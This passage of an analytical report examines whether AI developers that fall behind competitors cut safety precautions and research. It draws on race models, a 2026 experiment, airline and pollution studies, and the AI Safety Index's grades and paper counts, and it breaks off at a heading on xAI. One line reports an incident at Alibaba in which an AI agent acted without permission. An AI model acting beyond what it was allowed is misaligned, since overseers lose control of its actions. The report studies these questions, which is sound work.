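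Whether a company stays careful depends partly on whether it trusts its rivals to do the same. In an example with invented payoffs, caution is worth 4 to a company if its rival is also careful and 0 if the rival rushes. Rushing is worth 3 if the rival is careful and 1 if the rival also rushes. Caution is then the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful.

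Askell and colleagues argue that close competition makes this problem worse, because it raises the reward for rushing while the rival is careful. If that reward rises from 3 to 3.5, a company will stay careful only if it is more than 67% confident that its rival will too. Above 4, a rational company would rush even if it was certain that its rival would be careful. If the reward is only 2, because the company is too far behind to win by rushing, it will stay careful as long as it is more than 33% confident in its rival. The other models also give a distant competitor less reason to cut corners than a close one.

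Other industries also reward speed without racing to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make companies such as drug manufacturers pay for more of the harm they cause. The argument also depends on a reasonably large advantage from being first. Without one, a developer may do better by staying a little behind, learning from the leader's research and avoiding its mistakes.

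*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the expected length of the race matters. The developers in its model start out identical except for their strategies. Careful developers follow safety procedures at every step. Careless ones skip them and move faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. A third group begins carefully and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Developers tend to imitate successful strategies, so those strategies spread.

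Suppose skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. In a short race for a very large prize, two careless developers collect the prize 1.5 times as quickly as two careful ones, but only if they avoid a setback. Developers as a group are therefore better off being careful when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But a careless developer also takes the whole prize when it races a careful one, so careful behaviour spreads only when the chance of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though developers would all do better if everyone were careful.

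In a long race, the final prize is far away, so steady earnings along the way matter more. With a 60% chance of a setback, careless developers do better in short races, but careful developers and those that copy their rivals do better in long ones. A developer that expects the decisive system next year therefore has more reason to drop precautions than one that expects decades of ordinary competition. The 33% figure counts only developers' benefits and losses, so it does not measure how much risk is acceptable for the public.

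In Han and colleagues' race model, all developers start with equally capable AI, so it doesn't directly predict what happens to a developer that loses its lead. A developer in the model falls behind because it was careful while its rival was not. This complicates comparisons of real companies, because if careful developers tend to fall behind, trailing developers could look more safety-minded than leaders even if losing ground makes each of them cut back on safety.

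### Giving up or spending more

Economists have studied how much research firms do in similar races over patents and new products. In some models, a large gap discourages the firm behind, because extra spending is unlikely to close it. In others, a trailing firm spends more to catch up. Philippe Aghion and colleagues made an influential argument in 2005 that competition pushes firms with similar technology to innovate to escape their rivals. It can discourage firms that are far behind, however, since catching up would only bring them into a crowded market.

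A developer that falls behind could reduce its safety research in dollars by giving up, or as a share of its research spending by trying to catch up. Suppose it spends $1 billion a year on research, including $80 million on safety. If it gives up and halves all its research spending, safety spending falls to $40 million but remains 8% of the total. If it tries to catch up by spending another $500 million entirely on capabilities, safety spending stays at $80 million but falls to 5.3% of the total.

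A developer could also go through both stages. Stafford and colleagues expect that in a race that ends when one side gives up, effort and corner-cutting would both peak around the time that side is about to quit. This is a conjecture, because their model leaves out the cost of effort. If it is right, a developer that has trailed for a year and still hopes to recover may be more likely to neglect safety than one that has accepted third place.

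### From precautions to research

Most race models leave out safety research almost entirely. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, any team can be completely safe by accepting a lower score, without having to discover how. Real developers need safety research because they don't know how to make a very powerful system completely safe, however slowly they work.

| Model | Prediction for a trailing developer's precautions | Prediction for its safety research |
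|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities public | Fewer than the leader's, but more as the gap widens | None |
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities private | Fewest when the developer is weakest | None |
| Stafford and colleagues | It gambles if close and very hostile, and otherwise waits | None, since knowledge grows at a fixed rate |
| Askell and colleagues | They fall if rivals cut theirs or seem likely to | It falls too, where it slows development and wins few customers |
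| Han and colleagues | They fall in short races unless setbacks are very likely | None |
| Economic models of innovation races | None | Total research may fall far behind the leader and rise close to it, with no separate figure for safety |

Emery-Xu and colleagues come nearest to including spillovers. In one version of their model, the overall risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less and free-rides on its rival's precautions, rather than on its rival's discoveries. When neither side knows its capability, enmity is 1 and both sides' precautions count equally, each chooses half the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it would already have chosen the maximum.

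A small extension of the original model covers research that other teams can use. Suppose the trailing team finds and publishes a method that halves the score a team loses for each unit of safety. To overtake the leader, the trailing team must now cut its safety by twice as much as before, so the leader can double its own safety, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%.

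The trailing team gains nothing from this, because at enmity 1 it considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. At enmity 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.6 to 1, and the trailing team's payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.5. That is half the leader's gain, although the trailing team paid for the research. In this extension, a trailing developer's interest in publishing safety research depends largely on how much it minds losing. A desperate or hostile developer has the least reason to do such research, even when it would help the leader most.

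Closing a safety research group does little to speed up the next launch. But a developer in a short race might still move its safety researchers to capability work if their skills were useful there, or decide that a three-year project can't produce benefits before the race ends.

Published safety research could sometimes make a race more dangerous. In one low-enmity example from Stafford and colleagues, states hold back from using their most powerful technology when the risk of a disaster is above about 20% per attempt. Below about 17%, they use it at every stage. A discovery that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make each attempt safer but raise the overall chance of a disaster, because states would use the technology more. This effect is less likely between bitter rivals, who may already be using their most dangerous technology. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should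 sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it reduces the risk substantially.

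## An experiment and evidence from other industries

Race models show what a calculating developer would do under assumed rules. They don't show whether people who fall behind take more risks, and AI developers disclose too little for outsiders to answer that directly. A recent experiment put people in a simplified AI race, and economists have studied for decades whether firms in other industries become less safe when they run short of money. Like the race models, both kinds of evidence are about precautions.

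### A simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired online participants each acted for a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more of the experiment's currency in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

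A random setback could still wipe out all of the winner's earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards.

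Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main hypotheses. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected each player's general attitude to risk to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. They measured this attitude by asking everyone to pick one of six gambles. Both hypotheses failed. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

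The payoffs may explain why even a 90% maximum deterred so few people. If both players always choose Safe in a nine-round race with that maximum, they tie and each earns 59 units. A player who switches to Unsafe just once wins outright, with a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 units.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their hypotheses had failed. Such analyses are more likely to produce chance patterns. In one of the two fullest regressions, which controls for each player's first-round choice, the coefficient on being ahead is -0.296 (p = 0.048), meaning that each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. In the other, which leaves out the first-round choice, the coefficient is -0.238 (p = 0.113), not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

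Both coefficients apply only after a round in which both players chose Safe. Adding up the published coefficients gives the effect in other situations:

| Moves in the previous round | Change in odds of Unsafe per step behind, with first-round choice | Without first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | +34% | +27% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | +8% | +4% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | -16% | -19% |
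| Both chose Unsafe | -19% | -22% |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, less likely to choose it again when they were behind. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position across all four situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was also not significant at the 5% level. The data therefore don't fully support the paper's title.

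The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. After a player had chosen Safe, seeing the rival choose Unsafe raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by 80% to 90%, a significant result in both regressions. However, the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives weaker results for both the rival's move (p = 0.057) and position (p = 0.064). The effects of the rival's move and the player's position are also hard to separate, because a player loses ground only in a round when the rival chooses Unsafe and the player does not.

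Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers on average because of how the game is scored. Both players play the same number of rounds, and each Unsafe choice adds an extra half step, so the player with more Unsafe choices always wins. Over ten rounds, a player with six Unsafe choices finishes on 13 steps and a player with four finishes on 12. This is consistent with falling behind making people reckless, because the loser may have taken more risks after falling behind and still made fewer Unsafe choices in total.

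The scoring also makes it hard to compare players who are ahead with players who are behind. A player can be behind only by having chosen Safe more often so far, so cautious people tend to be behind and to keep choosing Safe. Controlling for the first-round choice partly corrects for this, which may be why the estimated effect of falling behind is larger in that regression.

A more serious problem is that trailing players had a reason to choose Unsafe even if they had given up on catching up. Losers never suffered a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 units every round at no risk. A trailing AI developer has no such protection, because its product can still cause an accident and the victims can sue.

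Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their race is short and stylised, and that players could harm only themselves. The players also had just a few pounds at stake and no employees, customers or regulators to answer to. The earlier contest experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review often found that people took more risks when they were unlikely to win. Together with those findings, the new experiment makes it plausible that some people respond to falling behind by taking risks, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many people do so or how much risk they take.

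### Firms that run short of money

Airlines are a useful test of whether financial trouble makes firms less careful, because they can't easily hide accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of sales) in the previous year. She used the earlier year's margin so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. She also controlled for the length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes in the industry.

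An operating margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. But when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, the association was larger and more precisely estimated. The result is therefore unlikely to merely reflect good managers making some airlines both safer and more profitable.

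The link was strongest at the smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin went with 2% to 3% fewer accidents. There was no clear link at the largest airlines. Accidents are so rare that this difference between large and small airlines could be due to chance, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. An extra point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2% to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones, but slightly more at large ones. These figures are less reliable than the accident figures because airlines differ in how readily they report incidents. To explain the difference between large and small airlines, Rose suggests that large ones may find it easier to raise money for safety, or that the regulator may watch them more closely.

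A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a different pattern. According to Brigham Young University, where the study originated, airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal, its likelihood of an accident was 7% lower. Managers may be most tempted to economise on safety when a target is just within reach. This resembles the race model in which a competitor slightly behind the leader gambles while one far behind holds back.

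Factories offer more data than airlines because inspectors visit them regularly. Golbe and Filer, in *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, used 5,492 inspections of 793 plants in 13 industries between 1972 and 1987. The inspections were by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, or by the programmes that some states run in its place. Plants whose owners had higher operating margins had fewer serious violations in every industry with a separate estimate. In the full sample, allowing for differences between industries roughly halved this link. The published version, Filer and Golbe (2003), *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety*, reports the effect only at the lowest margins, so a firm whose profits slip from excellent to good would not be expected to become less safe.

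Studies disagree about how debt affects workplace safety. Filer and Golbe found that among firms with low margins, those with more debt had safer workplaces. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rose with debt and after unexpected falls in cash flow. The studies could disagree because they measured safety differently. As Filer and Golbe point out, firms with a lot of debt may prefer safety equipment that lenders can easily check, so they may break fewer rules without being safer.

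More recent work on pollution gives better evidence that money trouble is a cause. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that US firms had more spills when their cash flow was low that year or had been low in earlier years. Cash flow in later years did not predict spills. It probably would have if bad management caused both the spills and the low cash flow. They also studied two natural experiments, in which outside events changed some firms' finances but not those of similar firms. Spills increased at firms that lost money and decreased at firms that gained it.

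The largest effect appears close to bankruptcy. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 US firms that needed permits to release pollutants into public waterways and eventually declared bankruptcy. As bankruptcy approached, they exceeded their permitted limits 50% more often. After they filed, compliance returned to its level from well before bankruptcy. This recovery is easier to explain by some relief from creditors, which left the firms with money to follow the rules, than by old equipment. Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, report in preliminary work that oil and gas firms also pollute more intensively as their finances worsen.

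Not every study links weak finances to poor safety. In their review of earlier work, Golbe and Filer list studies that found this link at railways and trucking companies, but also one that found none at nuclear power plants. Another found that more profitable airlines spent more on maintenance, but that maintenance spending was not significantly related to accidents. A cut in safety spending may therefore not show up in the accident record, at least for a while.

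On balance, firms seem to take fewer precautions when money is short, most clearly if they are small or near bankruptcy. This happened in industries where breaking safety rules could bring fines. But none of these studies is about trailing a competitor, which doesn't always leave a firm short of money, since an airline, for example, can lose market share and remain profitable.

### Two ways to go bankrupt

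A struggling firm might take less care partly because it lacks cash, but its owners' wish to keep it alive also matters. Trout describes a 2017 model of this motive by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. In simpler models, the owners of a firm that causes a huge accident lose only what the firm currently owns. Evans and Gilpatric point out that bankruptcy also costs them the profits they expected to make later. A firm can go bankrupt because its business does poorly or because it has to pay for an accident, and how much care it takes depends on which of these is the greater threat.

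Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm owns $200 million in assets and expects future profits worth $800 million. An accident would do $300 million of harm to others, more than the firm's assets could cover, so the owners would lose the company. A precaution costing $5 million would make the accident one percentage point less likely. The decision then depends on what the owners take into account:

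1. Society saves $3 million in expected harm, so on efficiency grounds the precaution is not worth $5 million.
2. Owners who considered only current assets would save an expected $2 million and would also decline.
3. Owners who want to keep the company stand to lose $1 billion, so the precaution is worth $10 million to them, and they buy it.
4. If the firm is so short of cash that spending $5 million makes it one percentage point more likely to fail anyway, the precaution costs the owners another $10 million in expected losses. They decline, and would still decline if the accident threatened $2 billion of harm.

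A firm that mainly fears paying for an accident may therefore take more care than is efficient, while a firm that mainly fears poor profits takes too little, even less than one whose owners ignore future profits. Evans and Gilpatric had in mind accidents such as pollution, where the victims aren't customers. If safety also attracts customers, as preventing everyday failures of AI models does, spending on it can reduce the risk of poor profits too.

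The airline and workplace studies fit this model, but as Trout notes, they also fit simpler explanations, such as tight budgets. There is also some evidence for the other half of the model, that fear of liability encourages care. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) studies a 2008 US court decision that made it harder for bankrupt firms to escape the cost of cleaning up certain pollutants. Creditors then risked bearing some of that cost, so they had reason to press firms near bankruptcy to pollute less. Bond prices fell and borrowing became more expensive, so investors evidently took the new liability seriously.

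### Developers with and without a rich parent

A trailing AI developer that belongs to a rich company is in no immediate danger of either kind of bankruptcy. Trout notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and compares this with damages of about $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks insurers could cover for one company. A parent of that size could pay for years of disappointing models and for most accidents. It would have more reason to worry about liability than about the AI division's losses, since an accident could also damage its other businesses. Falling behind would give it little financial reason to cut precautions, much as profits had no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines.

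The managers of the AI division may see it differently, because the parent can replace them, shrink the division or merge it with another if its models disappoint. Any of these could happen long before a rare accident. Trout cites research on dangerous technologies which found that managers are hard to hold accountable for very rare accidents because they typically hold a post for only a few years. A division can therefore behave as if it mainly feared poor results, even when its parent is in no danger. This matters less if the parent checks precautions itself than if it judges the division only by its models and sales.

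An independent developer that has fallen behind and depends on investors probably fears poor profits most. If investors doubt that it can catch up, they may stop funding it, and it could then fail within a year or two. A catastrophic accident is much less likely in that time, and if one happened, the developer could lose no more than it had. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a developer in this position takes too little care.

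That wouldn't be true of every independent developer. One with loyal customers, or enough money for several years, isn't in financial distress even if its models are mediocre. Another that sells mainly to hospitals or banks might fear liability more than slow sales, because a single serious failure could bring lawsuits and drive away most of its customers. Evans and Gilpatric also assume that a firm's possible profits cluster around one likely result. They recognise that a major product launch may instead be either a great success or a failure, in which case the amount of care need not fall steadily as money runs out. AI developers that have staked their future on one new model are in a similar position, so Evans and Gilpatric's predictions are less certain for them.

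### From precautions to research

None of these studies measured safety research. They counted accidents, injuries, rule violations, spills and Unsafe choices, which all concern precautions. An airline that skips maintenance is neglecting a method that already exists, and players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment couldn't make the Safe option cheaper by learning more about the technology.

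The findings about money may nevertheless apply more strongly to research. A firm short of cash still has to pay its lenders and suppliers, and inspectors may fine it if it neglects required precautions, but usually no contract or law obliges it to study how AI models fail. The benefits of research also come late, if at all, and many go to others. A developer short of time would probably drop precautions first, but one short of money could more easily cut research, which would save salaries and computing power.

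Fear of liability would do less to protect research than to encourage precautions. A developer worried about lawsuits has good reason to run more tests, add safeguards and keep records showing that it was careful. It has much less reason to fund research that might help the whole industry in five years, and it may even worry that its findings will help someone sue it. So the survival motive could plausibly lead a developer that fears poor profits to cut both precautions and research, but it would mostly lead one that fears lawsuits to add precautions.

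This remains an inference, and accident records can't test it. An airline that cuts maintenance may have more accidents the following year, which economists can count. But a developer that closes a research group will sell much the same products a year later, and nobody can count the discoveries the group would have made.

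## The AI Safety Index: do trailing developers do less?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is among the broadest public comparisons of what AI developers do about safety. The institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its first index in November 2024. The fourth, published in July 2026, grades nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead on capability. The trailing developers are Meta and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud in China, and Mistral in France.

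The leaders score well above the others and publish nearly all the safety research that the institute counted. But the figures are weak evidence that trailing developers cut their research after falling behind, because most of them had published none in the first place.

### How the institute grades companies

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance and accountability, information sharing, and existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities). Most of the evidence is public, such as research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news reports. The staff also survey each company about things it may not have disclosed, such as how it protects whistleblowers and who tested its latest model before release. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even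 as capabilities grow* (2026) names the four companies that did not answer the latest survey: Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

Seven outside experts then grade the companies. They include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, a co-author of two of the race models described earlier. Each expert grades only the domains in their field, on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3), and decides how much to weight each indicator. A company's score in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

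Two earlier editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Summer 2025 (July) and Winter 2025 (December), allow a comparison over time.

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change since Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
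| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 | |

Ranks in the index can mislead because some companies' scores are close together. In Winter 2025, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and Alibaba rose from eighth to sixth even though its score fell.

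### What the scores show about position

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in all three editions, and in the latest edition the lowest of them scored 0.69 points higher than Meta. If capability and safety scores were unrelated, the same three of the nine companies would lead both lists about once in 84 times. The association is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it comes almost entirely from the gap between these three companies and the rest.

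Among the leading developers, capability rank seems to matter little for safety. The lead in capability changed several times during the year the three editions cover, but the leaders' safety ranking stayed the same, and none of their scores changed by more than 0.1 between the last two editions.

The overall score is also a weak measure of research. Only two of the 37 indicators cover research directly, one on the technical safety research a company publishes and the other on its support for outside researchers. Most of the rest concern precautions, written commitments and disclosure. A company could close its research group and lose very little of its score if it kept testing its models and publishing the results.

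Both research indicators belong to the existential safety domain. Every trailing developer received an F in that domain in Summer 2026, as did the five that the Future of Life Institute had graded in Winter 2025. No leader received better than a D+. According to the institute, reviewers placed the leaders above the rest only because of their longer record of research and greater support for outsiders.

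DeepSeek and xAI had the two largest falls because their grades in some domains were lower than in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a two-page summary. DeepSeek dropped from D to F in both risk assessment and governance, and from C- to D- in information sharing. xAI dropped from D to F in governance and from C to D in information sharing. Both companies already had the lowest possible grade for existential safety, so a cut in research would hardly have shown in that grade.

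### Counting safety papers

The publication counts behind the research indicator are more useful for this question than the grades. They cover work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from models that pursue the wrong goals. Examples include interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, and methods for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. They exclude papers on hallucinations and the documents that companies release with new models.

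| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trailing developers publish much less safety research than the leaders. The three leaders published 114 of the 127 papers (90%), an average of 38 each, against about two each for the six trailing developers. But four of the six have a count of zero in every year, so their counts could not have fallen. These four look like developers with no research programme to begin with. Alibaba's count is tiny but has not clearly declined.

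DeepSeek's record is a rough test of whether a company cuts safety research when it loses ground. In January 2025 its R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. By April 2026, when the Future of Life Institute chose which companies to grade, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten. The institute found no qualifying safety paper from either period, so there is no sign that DeepSeek cut safety research because it fell behind.

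The early figures for the leading developers don't support a simple link between position and safety research either. OpenAI had the strongest model for most of 2023, after releasing GPT-4 in March, but it published two safety papers that year, while Anthropic published seven and Google DeepMind thirteen, although both were behind. These numbers are small enough that a change in one team's schedule could alter them noticeably.

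The counts come from a list that Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled up to July 2025. The institute's staff then extended it and added five companies he had not covered: DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI, Alibaba and Mistral. He and the staff may have used different criteria for what to include, so a small change between 2025 and 2026 means little. A short paper also counts as much as a two-year project.

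The institute's list can be partly checked against Delaney and Guest's review, which covered 80 papers, all from the three leaders, or about 2.6 a month. The list has 56 papers from the same companies for 2023 and 2024, or about 2.3 a month. The periods only partly overlap and the criteria differ, but the rates are close enough to suggest that the list is reasonable for the leaders. Delaney and Guest did not look at the trailing developers, so their review can't confirm the zeros.

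Those zeros are the least certain figures in the table. A search that works well for companies with English-language research blogs could miss papers in Chinese, or papers that a company's staff wrote with a university. It would also miss unpublished research. A zero is therefore good evidence that a developer adds little to public knowledge about AI safety, but weaker evidence that it does no safety research.

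Staff numbers would help to settle this, but companies rarely give them. The institute's survey asked each company how many full-time technical staff worked on its safety research teams, with immediate product safety counted separately from longer-term research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their teams without giving a number. Only Z.ai gave one, "10+", for a group it calls its Safety Center. It described the group's work as product safety, including filters and defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Most of that work is precaution rather than research, which would explain why Z.ai has a safety team but no qualifying papers.

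### Could something else explain the gap?

Size, rather than position in the race, could explain why some developers publish fewer safety papers. A developer with a twentieth of a leader's research budget that spends the same share on safety might publish about two papers in the time the leader takes to publish 38, and it could easily publish none. So the fact that Mistral published none doesn't prove that it values safety less than Google does. Size is a weaker explanation for developers with rich parent companies. Meta published nine papers and Alibaba four, though both could afford far more. xAI has no papers on the list, even though SpaceX valued it at about $250 billion when it bought the company in February 2026.

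Age explains some of the zeros, since xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek were all founded in 2023 and a new company usually builds a product before a research programme. But Z.ai was founded in 2019, two years before Anthropic, which had published seven papers on the list by the end of 2023.

Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it began as a safety research lab. OpenAI and DeepMind also had founders who worried early about the dangers of very capable AI. All three were hiring safety researchers long before anyone could say who would lead in 2026. The founders' early interest in safety may be the best rival explanation, because it accounts for the high counts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in a year when both were behind. It also fits the low count at Alibaba, which has plenty of money but came to AI from online retail and cloud computing.

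Safety research may have helped the leading developers get ahead, which would explain some of the association between developers' position and their safety research. Training from human feedback began partly as alignment work and made models more useful, and having strong safety researchers may help a developer recruit other researchers.

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral all release open weights, which affects their grades more than their paper counts. Users can often remove a downloaded model's safeguards by training it further, and resistance to such tampering is one of the index's indicators. But open weights let outside researchers examine a model in ways that Anthropic and OpenAI rarely permit, and DeepSeek also releases versions saved partway through training. A developer can therefore support a good deal of other people's safety research without writing a paper. A company can release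 open weights and still do its own safety research, as Meta did in 2024 with five papers.

National rules explain part of the low governance scores. China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers in AI safety, so Chinese companies have less reason to publish a whistleblowing policy. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to help them allow for this. Yet the three companies with failing grades come from three different jurisdictions, and the company with the lowest score is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek work under the same national rules but have different publication records.

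Answering the survey seems to raise a company's score. Meta did not answer in Winter 2025 but did in Summer 2026, and its score rose. xAI did the reverse, and its score fell. Completing the survey is one of the index's indicators, and the answers also fill gaps in the evidence for others. For example, the institute used Meta's answers to assess the company's whistleblowing policy. Other factors probably affected these two companies' scores more. Survey participation also can't explain why scores fell for Z.ai, which answered both times, and DeepSeek, which answered neither time.

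Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use of AI. DeepSeek's grade in that domain fell from D+ to D-, so the new indicators may account for some of its decline. Z.ai and Alibaba both improved in the same domain, so the indicators did not hurt every Chinese company.

Changes in the panel are harder to rule out. Six of the eight Winter 2025 reviewers stayed, two left, and Trager joined. A generally harsher panel would have marked down the leaders too, and their scores barely moved. But reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information. In the governance domain, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. If a lenient reviewer leaves, a company that discloses nothing can lose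 points without changing anything. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

DeepSeek's scores nearly tripled between July and December 2025 and then fell by more than half. Its count of safety papers stayed at zero throughout, so something other than the research on this list caused the swings.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. The index also reflects the institute's own priorities. One indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe. Someone who disagrees with the ban could ignore that indicator, but removing one of 37 indicators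 would not close a gap of 0.69 points.

### The Chinese developers and Mistral

Alibaba has the most substantial record of the three Chinese companies, with four papers since 2024. Both the team that builds its Qwen models and the wider company's security team do safety work. Reviewers thought Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against users' or developers' intentions, and credited it with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. The Future of Life Institute had earlier noted Alibaba's contribution to China's binding standards for watermarking AI-generated content so that others can identify it.

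Z.ai appears to have a working set of precautions. It told the institute that it logs all internal use of its models, checks the logs for abnormal activity, and has tested its ability to withdraw a faulty model worldwide within 12 hours. It also said it has an internal strategy for existential risk but has not published it because the field is changing quickly. Reviewers credited Z.ai with some safety research built into its products, but none of it appears in the institute's list of papers.

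DeepSeek discloses less than either. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that DeepSeek's employees were speaking more openly about the risks of advanced AI and that the company had helped write standards for managing them. By the following summer, the institute listed no progress for DeepSeek. Helping to write standards is useful to other developers, but it doesn't by itself produce new knowledge about how models fail.

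All three companies have signed a Chinese set of voluntary safety commitments, and none has published a safety framework of its own. The institute criticises them for leaving the problem to the government, which it calls "complete passivity". They may also have a practical reason, because a company that expects the state to decide what counts as safe has good reason to comply with the rules but little reason to pay for research into risks they don't yet cover. This would be equally true of a company in first place.

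Mistral finished last. It has no papers on the list and no published framework, although it promised to develop one when it signed the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The institute also says that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of the most advanced AI. If they think those risks are exaggerated, they would probably not fund research on them whether Mistral was ahead or behind.

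A company in Mistral's position could fairly object that an index with a whole domain on existential safety is a poor fit for developers that aren't trying to build superhuman AI. The institute partly accepted this argument in its Winter 2025 advice, where it told companies either to present a credible plan for controlling such systems or to make clear that they don't intend to build them. But Mistral would still do badly without that domain, because it also failed four of the other five.

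Of the six trailing developers, only Meta has published enough papers for a decline to be visible. It published five in 2024, one in 2025, and three in the first five months of 2026.

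## xAI and Meta: two developers trying to catch up

xAI and Meta have trailed the leading developers for most of the time since 2023, and each has a controlling owner rich enough to fund safety research whatever the rank of its models. In 2026 their safety records moved in opposite directions. Former xAI employees said the company had got rid of its safety team, while Meta published a broader safety framework and several safety reports. Both companies were trying to catch up, so their position in the race can't fully explain either record.

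### xAI's stated aims and late framework

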